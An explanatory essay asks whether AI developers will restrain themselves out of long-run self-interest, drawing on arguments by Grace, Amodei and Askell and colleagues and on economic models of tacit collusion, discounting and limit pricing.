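# Will AI developers restrain themselves out of long-run self-interest? The arguments and the evidence

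## What is the argument that AI developers will restrain themselves?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Criminals can misuse their models, the models can fail inside systems that people depend on, and some who run these companies think that a capable enough AI could escape human control. One response to these dangers is law, and another is to rely on developers to restrain themselves, on the theory that recklessness is bad for business in the long run.

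Self-restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing a profitable development or release without a legal order to do so. The argument is that a company will hold back because it expects to end up better off than if it had pressed on. People who make this argument propose different mechanisms. Some point to the risk of a disaster that would destroy the developer along with everyone else. Others point to customers, recruits and investors, who can go elsewhere. Some economists point to lawsuits. Game theorists observe that the same few rivals compete year after year, which gives them a chance to learn to hold back together. One of these mechanisms can fail while another works, so they are best assessed separately.

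### A disaster would ruin the developer too

Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks of their work, makes the best case that danger itself removes the reason to hurry. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty, because almost nobody gains from eating it. If powerful AI is bad enough for whoever builds it, then leaving it unbuilt is the same kind of choice, and good information is most of what people need to make it. In a 2023 essay for Time, she describes a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone can get across by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint, and he trusts his own footing more than Bob's.

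The obvious objection is that the companies are racing, and presumably know their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers that conduct doesn't reveal incentives. A room full of champions may be playing fierce chess when all the prizes are for checkers. That's right, but it also weakens the case for expecting restraint. If developers can misread their interests badly enough to race when racing is a mistake, then long-run self-interest doesn't reliably lead to restraint, however good the case for restraint may be. Grace doesn't predict that companies will stop. In *Time*, she warned that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune face different payoffs from everyone else.

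A bolder form of the argument does not rely on psychology. Fully rational and fully informed developers would have no reason to race towards extinction, because they would die too. On this view, the danger comes from ignorance rather than greed, and the solution is to find out what the systems will do before anyone deploys them widely.

How well this argument holds depends on who bears the loss. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the firm's profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger pedestrians, who had no part in the sale, as well as the people who bought the car.

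An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developer's owners too, so the harm would not fall only on outsiders. But a company's financial losses are capped at what it owns. A disaster that bankrupts the company and does the public a thousand times as much damage is no worse for the company financially than an ordinary bankruptcy, and Askell and colleagues note that this cap gives companies reason to underweight the worst outcomes. The appeal to shared disaster therefore works best for extinction, and much less well for the wide range of accidents that would kill many people but leave the developer's executives alive.

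### Customers, recruits and courts

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of the argument based on customer demand in a June 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. He argued that people won't want dangerous machines, so nobody has an incentive to build them, and that if engineers can't make a system safe, they won't build it. His precedents were nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, which their backers gave up as too dangerous. Orion is a weak precedent because the government paid for it, so its end isn't evidence that a company would forgo profit. In the same interview, LeCun called chatbots of the ChatGPT type "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years, by 2028. So far, customer demand for these systems has been strong, and developers have kept scaling them up.

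Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more detailed account of how a market could reward caution. In what he calls the "race to the top", firms copy each other's precautions to win staff, customers and trust. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its precautions because its rivals may lower theirs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the race to the top works in hiring. When a candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the new recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it needs no central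 direction.

This mechanism can work on a rival firm that has no conscience, as long as good researchers who have one are scarce. But candidates can reward only what they can see from outside, so a published policy will spread between firms more easily than a quiet decision not to train a model. Matching X also has to hurt a rival less than losing the recruits would. Publishing risk assessments probably meets that condition, but pausing development for six months probably doesn't. Amodei draws on his own experience and doesn't say what X was, so his account doesn't show how much the copied practices burdened the companies that adopted them.

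Amodei, the chief proponent of the race to the top, also concedes that commercial pressure towards the bottom is "very real". He writes that this race has the most influence when the careful company is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He treats it as a way to offset competitive pressure, and in the same essay he also proposes legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

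Whether buyers and investors really punish recklessness is an empirical question, and sceptics point to companies that remained giants after scandals. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* cites Volkswagen after its emissions fraud and Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes.

Legal liability could restrain developers where customers don't. The economist Robin Hanson, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), argued that the organisations supplying AI usually test and monitor it closely, because testing is cheap and because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. When a system misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its maker and its customers. Hanson assumes a world of many similarly able suppliers and mostly gradual change, in which the worst failures resemble managers stealing from a firm's owners, which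 is bad for the owners but survivable for everyone else. However, where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

Liability is therefore a borderline case of self-restraint. The company chooses to delay without a court order, but legislators and judges determine the damages it is trying to avoid. Liability also depends on someone surviving to sue, which no statute can change.

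### Rivals who meet again

The remaining version of the argument concerns what rivals do to one another. Grace gives a simple example from game theory in which two players, A and B, each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
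|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (9 rather than 0) or builds (−1 rather than −10), and the same is true for B. So both build and end up with −1, when both could have had 0 by holding back. If they had agreed to hold back, each would be tempted to defect, meaning to break the agreement and gain at the other's expense.

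Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses ten units and a 50 per cent chance that the original contest goes ahead.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should now do whatever B does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is stable in this game because neither side gains by abandoning it alone, but unfortunately mutual building is stable for the same reason.

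Which of the two happens depends on how much each company trusts the other. Askell and colleagues say that in a single round, a company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating, given the probability *p* that the other side cooperates, exceeds its expected payoff from defecting. With the numbers in the table, holding back has an expected payoff of −10(1 − *p*) and building has one of −*p* − 6(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above 0.8, so even in the friendlier game, a company has to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too.

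The odds of disaster determine which game the players are in. With these stakes, building against a restrained rival is the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Above 90 per cent, neither player should build, whatever the other does. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and that human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times a research budget. If the disaster is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the 45 per cent threshold falls to about 8 per cent. Two developers could therefore agree on the risk and still disagree about whether racing is worthwhile, because one of them considers extinction worse than the other does.

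Repetition can also change the game. When the same players face a prisoner's dilemma over and over, a defector invites retaliation and forfeits the other side's future cooperation, and Askell and colleagues point out that the payoffs may then come to look more like a stag hunt's. (How much future profit it takes to outweigh one good betrayal is a question with an exact answer, which comes next.) They list five things that make cooperation likelier:

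- confidence that the others will cooperate
- a large gain if everyone does
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small gain for one that defects alone
- a large loss if everyone defects

Real rivals can also talk, make commitments and watch whether others keep them, as Grace noted in Time. But they can only punish each other for breaking commitments if there are later rounds. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI advances very fast, development may be closer to a one-shot game, with little time to punish anyone.

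Some researchers make a similar case for countries. Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium* presents a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues on why self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The result doesn't carry over to companies without more argument, because a government can order its own companies to stop but a company can't order its competitors to.

### Why the usual incentives look weaker for AI

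Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argue that market forces, liability law and regulation give companies in general reasons to make safe products. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time should take those reasons seriously. They find that AI companies have the same incentives in a weaker form, and they do not conclude that the industry could regulate itself.

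Most buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, any more than they can judge aviation software, so they can't pay extra for the safer one. Waiting for failures to reveal the difference is dangerous if the failures are irreversible. Developers also have trouble measuring the risk, and an overconfident one may underinvest in safety without meaning to. Unsafe AI can also harm people who had no part in buying it, such as defendants when a court buys biased risk-scoring software. Regulation could correct some of this, but regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and AI companies can generally relocate.

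Competition makes safety worse if speed is valuable. A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain in customers, data or position from releasing before rivals. The leader can tie in users who would find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce chips and researchers early. Suppose one company trims its safety work to go faster. This improves its expected place in the race at the others' expense, so they trim too. They end up in roughly the order they started in, with more dangerous products. In the extreme case, Askell and colleagues write, the companies cut so much that winning is barely worth it even for the winner. A more recent economic model described by UChicago Harris has the same trade-off, in which resources that go into speed can't go into safety.

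Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the premise about speed may be wrong. Companies that arrive late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If this is true of AI, developers give up less by being cautious than the premise implies. Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as covering the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which surely care about getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together raised safety standards. That is not very encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on self-interest alone, because an industry may behave well largely because of pressure from outsiders.

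In an April 2026 Financial Times column, *AI companies are just companies*, Robert Armstrong makes the sceptic's case without qualification. He writes that these firms will maximise returns to shareholders up to the limits of the law, and that when this conflicts with their principles, "profit will win every time". He attributes this to their need for capital. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in a single round from investors who demand high returns, and the industry would soon need more. Investors, he argues, will push out an executive who is too cautious. Armstrong is sure that Amodei means what he says about safety, but thinks it makes no difference.

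Taken literally, the claim that profit wins is compatible with the self-interest argument, whose proponents think restraint is the profitable course, given enough time. The dispute is therefore over how long investors will wait. Economists treat this as discounting, or valuing money less the later it arrives. The discount factor is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, between 0 and 1, and a higher factor means a more patient firm. With a yearly factor of 0.95, $100 due in ten years is worth about $60 now. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth less than $3, and a company that discounts so steeply will give up almost no profit today for a reputation that pays off in a decade.

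Financial Times columnist Armstrong cites as evidence of investors' impatience the day when a report that OpenAI had missed internal sales and user targets moved the whole Nasdaq. This evidence is weak because investors value AI companies for profits many years away, so bad news about growth would shake the market even if every shareholder were patient. His better argument is that a developer that must soon go back to investors for computing money depends on them, and so can't be much more patient than they are.

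People inside the companies don't seem to trust self-restraint either. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a growing number of the industry's leaders and scientists doubt that they can safely slow down alone. They want governments, competitors and other outsiders to make the whole field hold back. Players in either of the two games above might ask for this, since in both a company does badly by stopping alone. But the request is hard to reconcile with the idea that each developer's private interest is already enough to restrain it.

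### Why compare AI developers with firms that set prices?

AI developers have had only a few years to show whether they will restrain themselves, but economists have a much longer record of other firms giving up profit now for profit later. One example is limit pricing, in which an established firm charges less than it profitably could in order to discourage new competitors. This resembles a leading AI developer holding back alone. Another example is a cartel, in which competing firms agree to restrict output, prices or some other form of competition. Each member passes up sales today so that the price stays high later, which resembles several AI developers holding back together.

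The question here is whether firms stay patient when one of them can profit by not waiting, so it hardly matters that cartels cheat customers while an agreement to test AI more carefully might protect them. It matters more who collects the later reward. A firm that prices low to keep out entrants keeps the market for itself, whereas a developer that holds back a dangerous model bears the cost alone and shares the benefit with every rival. Cartels are the closer match, because each member's restraint props up the price for all of them, and each would rather the others held back. But cartel members can see their reward in the price they charge, while a disaster that developers prevent doesn't appear in their accounts.

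### Four tests

A company's announcement that it has restrained itself proves little, so the same four questions apply to every case, in AI or any other industry.

One test of restraint is whether the developer gave anything up. A developer that delays a product nobody was ready to buy has given up nothing. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. This is the right kind of claim, and assessing it requires knowing how much Anthropic sacrificed and when.

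Rivals can sometimes exploit a company's restraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounts that early in 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models after the company refused it on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The blogger Scott Alexander had described the general problem in Astral Codex Ten in 2022, when he wrote that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly slow the ones capable of shame and hand the lead to those just behind them. Restraint is easy when no competitor can take advantage of it, so restraint in those conditions is weak evidence of how companies will act when a competitor can.

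If long-run self-interest is what restrains a company, the restraint should survive the first time the company could profit by abandoning it. Good behavior just after a scandal is weak evidence of this, because nearly any company will behave well for two weeks.

The hardest question is whether self-interest explains restraint better than law, conscience or lack of capacity, because several of these can operate at once. A company that is short of chips can present a delay as prudence, and one that expects legislation may behave well to head it off. Conscience is even harder to isolate. Askell and colleagues model companies as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, and say they don't find that picture plausible, since the people who run and staff these companies care what their products do. If so, some of the restraint on record is the work of particular people and may end when they leave.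 Self-interest, if the argument is right, would also restrain their successors, and rivals who never had any scruples.

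## When does future profit outweigh the gain from breaking ranks?

Economists have an exact answer for the simplest case, in which firms care only about profit. Suppose *N* identical firms sell the same product and together make a profit of 100 a year as long as they all keep the price high. Each firm gets 100/*N*. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes every customer and earns the whole 100. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit from then on.

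Each firm holds back as long as all the others have, and competes without limit once anyone defects. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy, an idea that goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). (A supergame is a game that the same players repeat.) The threat is credible because once the others are selling at cost, a firm can't gain by charging more. The strategy needs no contract, and in principle the firms don't have to talk.

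Write δ for the discount factor. The profit from holding back forever, in today's money, is

(100/*N*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (100/*N*) / (1 − δ)

A defector gets 100 once and nothing afterwards. Holding back is at least as good if (100/*N*) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which simplifies to

**δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N***

Two firms therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and five firms need 0.8. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same condition and restates it in terms of interest rates. Two firms can hold back together at any interest rate up to 100 per cent per period, three at up to 50 per cent, and five at up to 25 per cent. An extra firm makes restraint harder because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others.

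The 100 cancels out of the calculation. Doubling the profit doubles both the gain from breaking ranks and the punishment for it, so the amount of money in AI is not in itself a reason to expect restraint or to rule it out.

### How quickly rivals find out

So far the rivals have responded after one period. The detection lag is the time between a firm's defection and its rivals' finding out. If it lasts *L* periods, the defector collects 100 in each of them, which is worth 100 × (1 − δᴸ) / (1 − δ) today. The condition becomes

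**δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/*N***

With five firms and a lag of four periods, δ has to be at least the fourth root of 0.8, or about 0.95.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ with a lag of one period | Lowest δ with a lag of four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Fast detection can therefore make up for impatience. Even with a yearly discount factor of 0.7, five companies could restrain one another if they caught defectors within about seven months. With a factor of 0.95, they could take more than four years to catch them. The argument that investors are too impatient for restraint to last is incomplete without an estimate of how long a developer could cheat unnoticed.

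Buyers can make collusion harder to sustain by placing larger, less frequent orders. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among the suppliers. A supplier that undercut the others would then win a larger contract, and the others would have to wait longer for a chance to retaliate.

### When defecting wins less than everything

A defector in a real industry rarely takes the whole market, and its rivals rarely end up with nothing. Call a firm's profit per period *H* while everyone holds back, *D* while it is defecting undetected, and *C* once everyone competes. The same steps as before give

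**δᴸ ≥ (*D* − *H*) / (*D* − *C*)**

The five-firm case has *H* = 20, *D* = 100 and *C* = 0, which gives 0.8 again. If a defector could take only half the joint profit, the threshold would fall to 0.6. If it could take all of it but each firm still earned 10 under open competition, the threshold would rise to 0.89. Grace's prisoner's dilemma from the previous section has *H* = 0, *D* = 9 and *C* = −1, so if her two players met every year, they would need a discount factor of 0.9.

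The last case is the worrying one for AI. As *C* approaches *H*, the threshold approaches 1, and once competition pays as well as restraint, no amount of patience is enough. Members of a price cartel know that competition will cost them money, because the price will drop. AI developers can't be so sure. If they would earn as much by racing as by all waiting, the threat to resume racing doesn't frighten anyone. (The possibility that racing ends in a disaster for all of them changes these payoffs, and a later section deals with it.)

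### Endings and prizes

Future profit deters a firm less if the firm might not survive to earn it. If in each period there is a probability *h* that an outsider's invention wipes out all the existing firms, δ(1 − *h*) replaces δ. With five firms and a 10 per cent chance per period, the threshold for δ rises from 0.8 to 0.89. At 20 per cent it reaches 1, and restraint is impossible for any firm that discounts the future at all. Two firms could sustain restraint at any probability below 50 per cent if they valued future profit enough.

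Restraint is harder to sustain when everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so everyone defects in it. Cooperating in the round before then brings no future benefit, so everyone defects there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end the classic example of this problem. They also discuss how cooperation can survive for most of a long game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "irrational" and will cooperate or retaliate against its own interest. AI developers who expect the contest to end, but disagree about when, are probably closer to a game with an uncertain end than to one with a fixed end.

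Many people in AI expect the contest to end with a winner. Ivaldi and colleagues model two firms, either of which may hit on an invention that drives the other out of business. The threshold is the same as when an outsider makes the invention, and the value of winning doesn't affect it, because in their model a defector is no more likely to make the invention than a firm that holds back. In a race to build more capable AI, however, going faster improves a company's chances of winning.

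A chance of keeping the whole market permanently makes a large difference. In the earlier example of five firms sharing 100 a year, with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, holding back is worth 400 to each firm and defecting is worth 100. If defecting also brings some chance of keeping the whole market permanently, which would be worth another 1,900, a firm should defect when it puts that chance above about 16 per cent. Extra patience hardly helps, because it makes the permanent prize more valuable too. Even a firm that barely discounted the future would defect if the chance were above 20 per cent, its present share of the market.

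Breaking ranks can win a prize of this sort even without superintelligence. Where customers want to use what everyone else uses, a brief price cut can tip the market towards one firm for years, and rivals then find it hard to retaliate because its customers are locked in. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion is hard to sustain in such markets.

### Growth, and firms that aren't alike

Growth should make restraint easier to sustain, because it makes future profits larger relative to the immediate gain from breaking ranks. If profits grow at a rate *g* per period, δ(1 + *g*) replaces δ. At 50 per cent growth, the threshold for δ with five firms falls from 0.8 to 0.53. But this assumes that no new firms enter, and growing markets attract them. With two firms, a 50 per cent chance in each period that an entrant will spoil the market for that period raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67.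 The growth also has to be in the profits that firms earn while holding back. If slower AI development means slower growth, developers can't count on the full effect.

Differences between the firms mostly make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that customers will buy one unit per period at any price up to 10, and that one firm can make it for 4 while the other needs 5. If they share the market equally, the cheaper firm earns 3 per period. If it defects, it earns 6 once, and in the price war that follows it can sell at just under 5 and still make almost 1 per period. Because this punishment is milder, the firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.6, instead of 0.5, to hold back. If its rival's cost were above 7, it would earn more in a price war than by sharing equally, so it would defect whatever its discount factor. In the original example, giving the cheaper firm about 55 per cent of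 the market lowers the threshold to 0.55.

A firm with a better product, like one with lower costs, is harder for rivals to punish. So the developer with the best model, whose restraint would slow the field most, is also the one its rivals are least able to punish.

Firms may differ in patience as well. In the basic model, a firm with discount factor δ will hold back only if it gets at least 1 − δ of the joint profit. Two firms with a factor of 0.8 need 20 per cent each, which leaves at most 60 per cent for a third, and the third will accept that only if its own factor is at least 0.4. A firm that cared only about the current period would need all of the joint profit. Patience can also change over time, and *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) shows that the profits firms can sustain depend on how much the discount factor varies as well as on its level.

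The type of activity being restrained also matters. An agreement to slow the growth of AI capabilities is an agreement about research, and Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely". Rivals can't easily see what a laboratory is doing, the results are uncertain, and a project can run for a long time before outsiders learn of it. This objection applies less to an agreement about something easier to observe, such as release dates, but such an agreement would also restrain firms less.

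### Price wars without cheating

In the basic model, the threat always deters cheating, so nobody ever has to carry it out. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines markets where firms can't observe one another's output. The firms see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak.

The firms in this model agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume holding back. No firm in the model ever cheats, and they all know this, so when the price falls they understand that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if they let the low price pass, any firm could later cheat and blame weak demand.

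In their worked example, the firms see prices weekly, there is a 2.5 per cent chance each week of a false alarm, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one war a year. (Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s were similar.)

In a simpler version of the model, which Ivaldi and colleagues take from a textbook by Jean Tirole, two firms share a market in which demand occasionally vanishes, and a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it. The more often demand vanishes, the longer a price war has to last to deter undercutting. With a discount factor of 0.9, it has to last two periods if demand vanishes 10 per cent of the time, and eight if it vanishes 40 per cent of the time. Above about 44 per cent, even a permanent price war wouldn't deter undercutting.

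AI developers could easily face the same confusion. If a rival releases an unexpectedly good AI system, it may have broken a promise to slow down, or it may have found a better algorithm. Under the model, developers will sometimes race even though all of them kept their word, and a bout of racing doesn't prove that restraint is over.

But this applies to AI only in part. Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms choose only how much to produce, and that describes AI poorly. More importantly, prices can go back up after a price war, whereas developers who race for ten weeks will still have the stronger models afterwards. The nearest case in Ivaldi and colleagues is a firm that builds a factory it can't unbuild, so its rivals have to adapt. They find that such investments can make collusion harder, especially if demand isn't growing.

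### The temptation of a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that firms find it hardest to refrain from undercutting each other when demand is high. The gain from undercutting depends on current demand, while the punishment depends on average future demand, so an unusually good year increases the gain but not the punishment.

Suppose that demand is equally likely to be 50 per cent above or below its average in any period. Five firms then need a discount factor of about 0.86 to keep the full monopoly price in good periods, compared with 0.8 when demand is steady. Rotemberg and Saloner show that less patient firms can still cooperate by charging somewhat less during the boom, which reduces the gain from undercutting enough to deter it. Restraint should therefore be partial in good times, and break down completely only if the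 firms can't settle on anything between full cooperation and none.

This is consistent with the result about growth, because lasting growth makes future profit more valuable relative to present profit, and a boom does the opposite. Whether AI counts as growing or booming depends on what developers expect. If they think the next two years will decide who leads for the next twenty, they are in an extreme boom, however fast revenue grows afterwards.

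Evidence from other industries gives the theory only modest support. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of prices and margins in manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. It did find that prices in high-margin industries were more likely to move against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

### What debt does

In *Capital Structure in Repeated Oligopolies*, Maksimovic (1988) argues that heavy debt gives a firm's shareholders more reason to break ranks. If a company owes a lot, most of its future profit will go to lenders, and the shareholders' own losses are capped, so they have little to lose from a price war. By defecting, they can collect one large profit, pay that period's debt, and let the company fail when the price war starts.

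Piccolo and Spagnolo (2014), in *Debt, Managers and Cartels*, write the result as a formula. If each firm earns π by holding back and owes *b* per period, the condition is

**δ ≥ 1 − (π − *b*) / (*N*π − *b*)**

Five firms that each earn 20 per period and have no debt need a discount factor of at least 0.8 to sustain restraint, meaning they value next period's profit at 80% or more of this period's. If each owes 10 per period, the minimum rises to 0.89, and if each owes 16, it rises to 0.95. Firms can therefore borrow only so much before restraint fails.

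Cartels seem to behave accordingly. *Capital Structure Under Collusion* (Ferrés, Ormazabal and colleagues, 2016) studied 93 American firms that authorities had caught in international price-fixing cartels. Their debt relative to their size fell when the collusion began and was lower than other firms' while it lasted. The drop was concentrated among the firms with the most debt and in boom years, when the temptation to defect should be strongest. Undetected cartels may have been different.

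Debt can have the opposite effect if managers rather than shareholders make the decisions. A manager whose company goes bankrupt may lose a job and a reputation, and these losses may be worse the more the company owes. Piccolo and Spagnolo show that debt can then support collusion. *Collusion through debt and managers* (Fiocco, Piccolo and Spagnolo, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion, as long as the manager's personal cost rises steeply enough with the severity of the company's distress.

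Whether AI developers raise equity or debt therefore matters. New shareholders may be impatient, but they would lose their share of future profits if restraint collapsed. Debt weakens shareholders' reason to hold back because lenders are owed a fixed amount.

### The folk theorem

A group of firms can meet all of these conditions and still compete as hard as ever. The reason is the folk theorem. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, if players are patient enough, almost any set of payoffs can last, provided that each player gets more than the others could force it down to. With three or more players, the theorem also requires a technical condition. The payoffs that can last include those from full restraint, half-hearted restraint, and lopsided arrangements in which one firm does most of the holding back.

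Constant rivalry always remains an equilibrium too. In the pricing model, a firm that expects its competitors to sell at cost in every period can't gain by holding back, however patient it is. Patient firms could sustain a better outcome, but this one remains possible. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below 0.5. At 0.5 there are many equilibria, including permanent defection.

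Economists often avoid this problem by assuming, as Rotemberg and Saloner do, that firms will settle on the most profitable equilibrium. That may be reasonable for a few executives who can meet privately and agree on a price, but it is a bigger assumption for AI developers, who would first have to agree on what counts as holding back.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the theory is better at ruling cooperation out than at predicting it. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as players gained experience. Their 2016 paper, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found that people cooperate more when the theory allows it, but many still don't. Fudenberg and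 Maskin themselves wrote in 1993 that the theory "does not make sharp predictions".

Ivaldi and colleagues similarly warn competition authorities that theory alone can't establish whether the firms in a particular market are colluding. Investigators have to look at what the firms have done.

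## Have dominant firms given up profit to keep rivals out?

In limit pricing, a firm charges less than it could in order to keep rivals out, giving up profit today without needing anyone's cooperation. This makes it a simpler test of corporate patience than an agreement among rivals, which works only if the others keep to it too.

The idea goes back to the 1930s and 1940s, and economists mostly associate it with Joe Bain, who wrote about it in 1949. Suppose a firm has a market to itself and would earn the most by charging 7, while a newcomer would need a price of at least 5 to cover its costs. If the established firm (the incumbent) charges just under 5, nobody enters, so it can keep earning a profit, though a smaller one each year than it could earn at 7.

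An incumbent that keeps its price low to deter a newcomer can raise it once the newcomer has entered, and two firms sharing a market often both earn more at a higher price. A newcomer that foresees this will ignore the low price. Early models avoided the problem by having newcomers expect the incumbent to keep its price, an assumption that *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing* (Gedge, Roberts and Sweeting, 2014) describes as arbitrary. Economists of the Chicago school therefore concluded that a firm that cuts prices before a rival enters gives up profit without keeping the rival out.

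### How a low price can prove something

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1982 that the idea could work after all. In their model, the newcomer doesn't know how efficient the incumbent is, so it tries to infer this from the incumbent's price.

Suppose that customers buy 10 − *p* units when the price is *p*. The incumbent makes each unit for either 2 or 4, and only the incumbent knows which. A newcomer's own cost is 4 per unit, and it has to pay 3 to set up. If it enters, the two firms each decide how much to sell, and a standard model of competition between two firms (Cournot's) gives these results:

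| | Incumbent's cost is 2 | Incumbent's cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Price that earns the incumbent most today | 6 | 7 |
| Incumbent's profit at that price | 16 | 9 |
| Incumbent's profit if the newcomer enters | 11.1 | 4 |
| Newcomer's profit, after paying to set up | −1.2 | 1 |

The newcomer wants to enter only if the incumbent's costs are high. There are two periods, and the newcomer decides whether to enter after the first. The incumbent's discount factor is 0.8.

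A low-cost incumbent can't prove its costs are low by announcing them, because a high-cost one would make the same announcement. A high-cost firm would also be willing to charge 6 to pass as a low-cost one. It would earn 8 instead of the 9 it earns at a price of 7, but keeping the newcomer out is worth 5 to it next period, or 4 in today's money. At a price of 5, its profit would fall to 5 and the loss of 4 would exactly cancel the gain, so pretending becomes unprofitable only below that price.

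The low-cost firm can afford to go that low. At a price of 5, it earns 15 instead of 16 but protects 4.9 in profit next period, which is worth 3.9 today. It therefore charges slightly less than 5, while a high-cost firm charges 7, so the newcomer can tell them apart. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

The low-cost firm has given up profit to prove that its costs really are low. The newcomer enters in exactly the cases where it would have entered if it had known the firm's costs from the start, and customers get a lower price in the meantime. The firm also sells about 5 units instead of 4, which matters a good deal for the comparison with AI.

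A low price isn't always a sacrifice, though, because a firm with a big enough cost advantage can deter newcomers with its ordinary price. If the efficient firm's cost were 0, its ordinary price would already be 5, and it would have to give up almost no profit to show that its costs are low. *Dynamic limit pricing*, a paper in the RAND Journal of Economics, finds similar cases in a longer game, where an efficient firm immediately reveals that it is efficient by charging its usual monopoly price.

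With only two periods, the incumbent needs to show only once that its costs are low. If newcomers could enter in any year but its costs never changed, one low price would still be enough to convince them, and it could then go back to charging its full price. Gedge and colleagues let costs drift, so last year's price is a poor guide to this year's costs. In their model the incumbent has to keep showing that its costs are low, and its price stays low until somebody enters.

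### Letting the market go slowly

A dominant firm can also choose something between keeping everyone out and ignoring them. Darius Gaskins (1971) modelled rivals who arrive gradually, and arrive faster the further the price is above the level that would keep them out. The firm then chooses how quickly to lose its position. (Gaskins's newcomers also take the current price as a promise about the future, so his model has the weakness that Milgrom and Roberts later fixed.)

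The table uses invented figures for a firm that can charge a high, middle or low price. Its profit then shrinks at a steady rate as rivals take its customers. The last three columns show the value today of all its profits.

| Price | First-year profit | Business lost each year | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 15% | 174 | 426 | 519 |
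| Middle | 90 | 6% | 170 | 584 | 841 |
| Low | 50 | none | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

The firm does best with the middle price if its discount factor is between about 0.57 and 0.93, even though it loses nearly half its business in ten years. A more patient firm would do better to defend its whole position, and a less patient one to take as much profit as it can right away.

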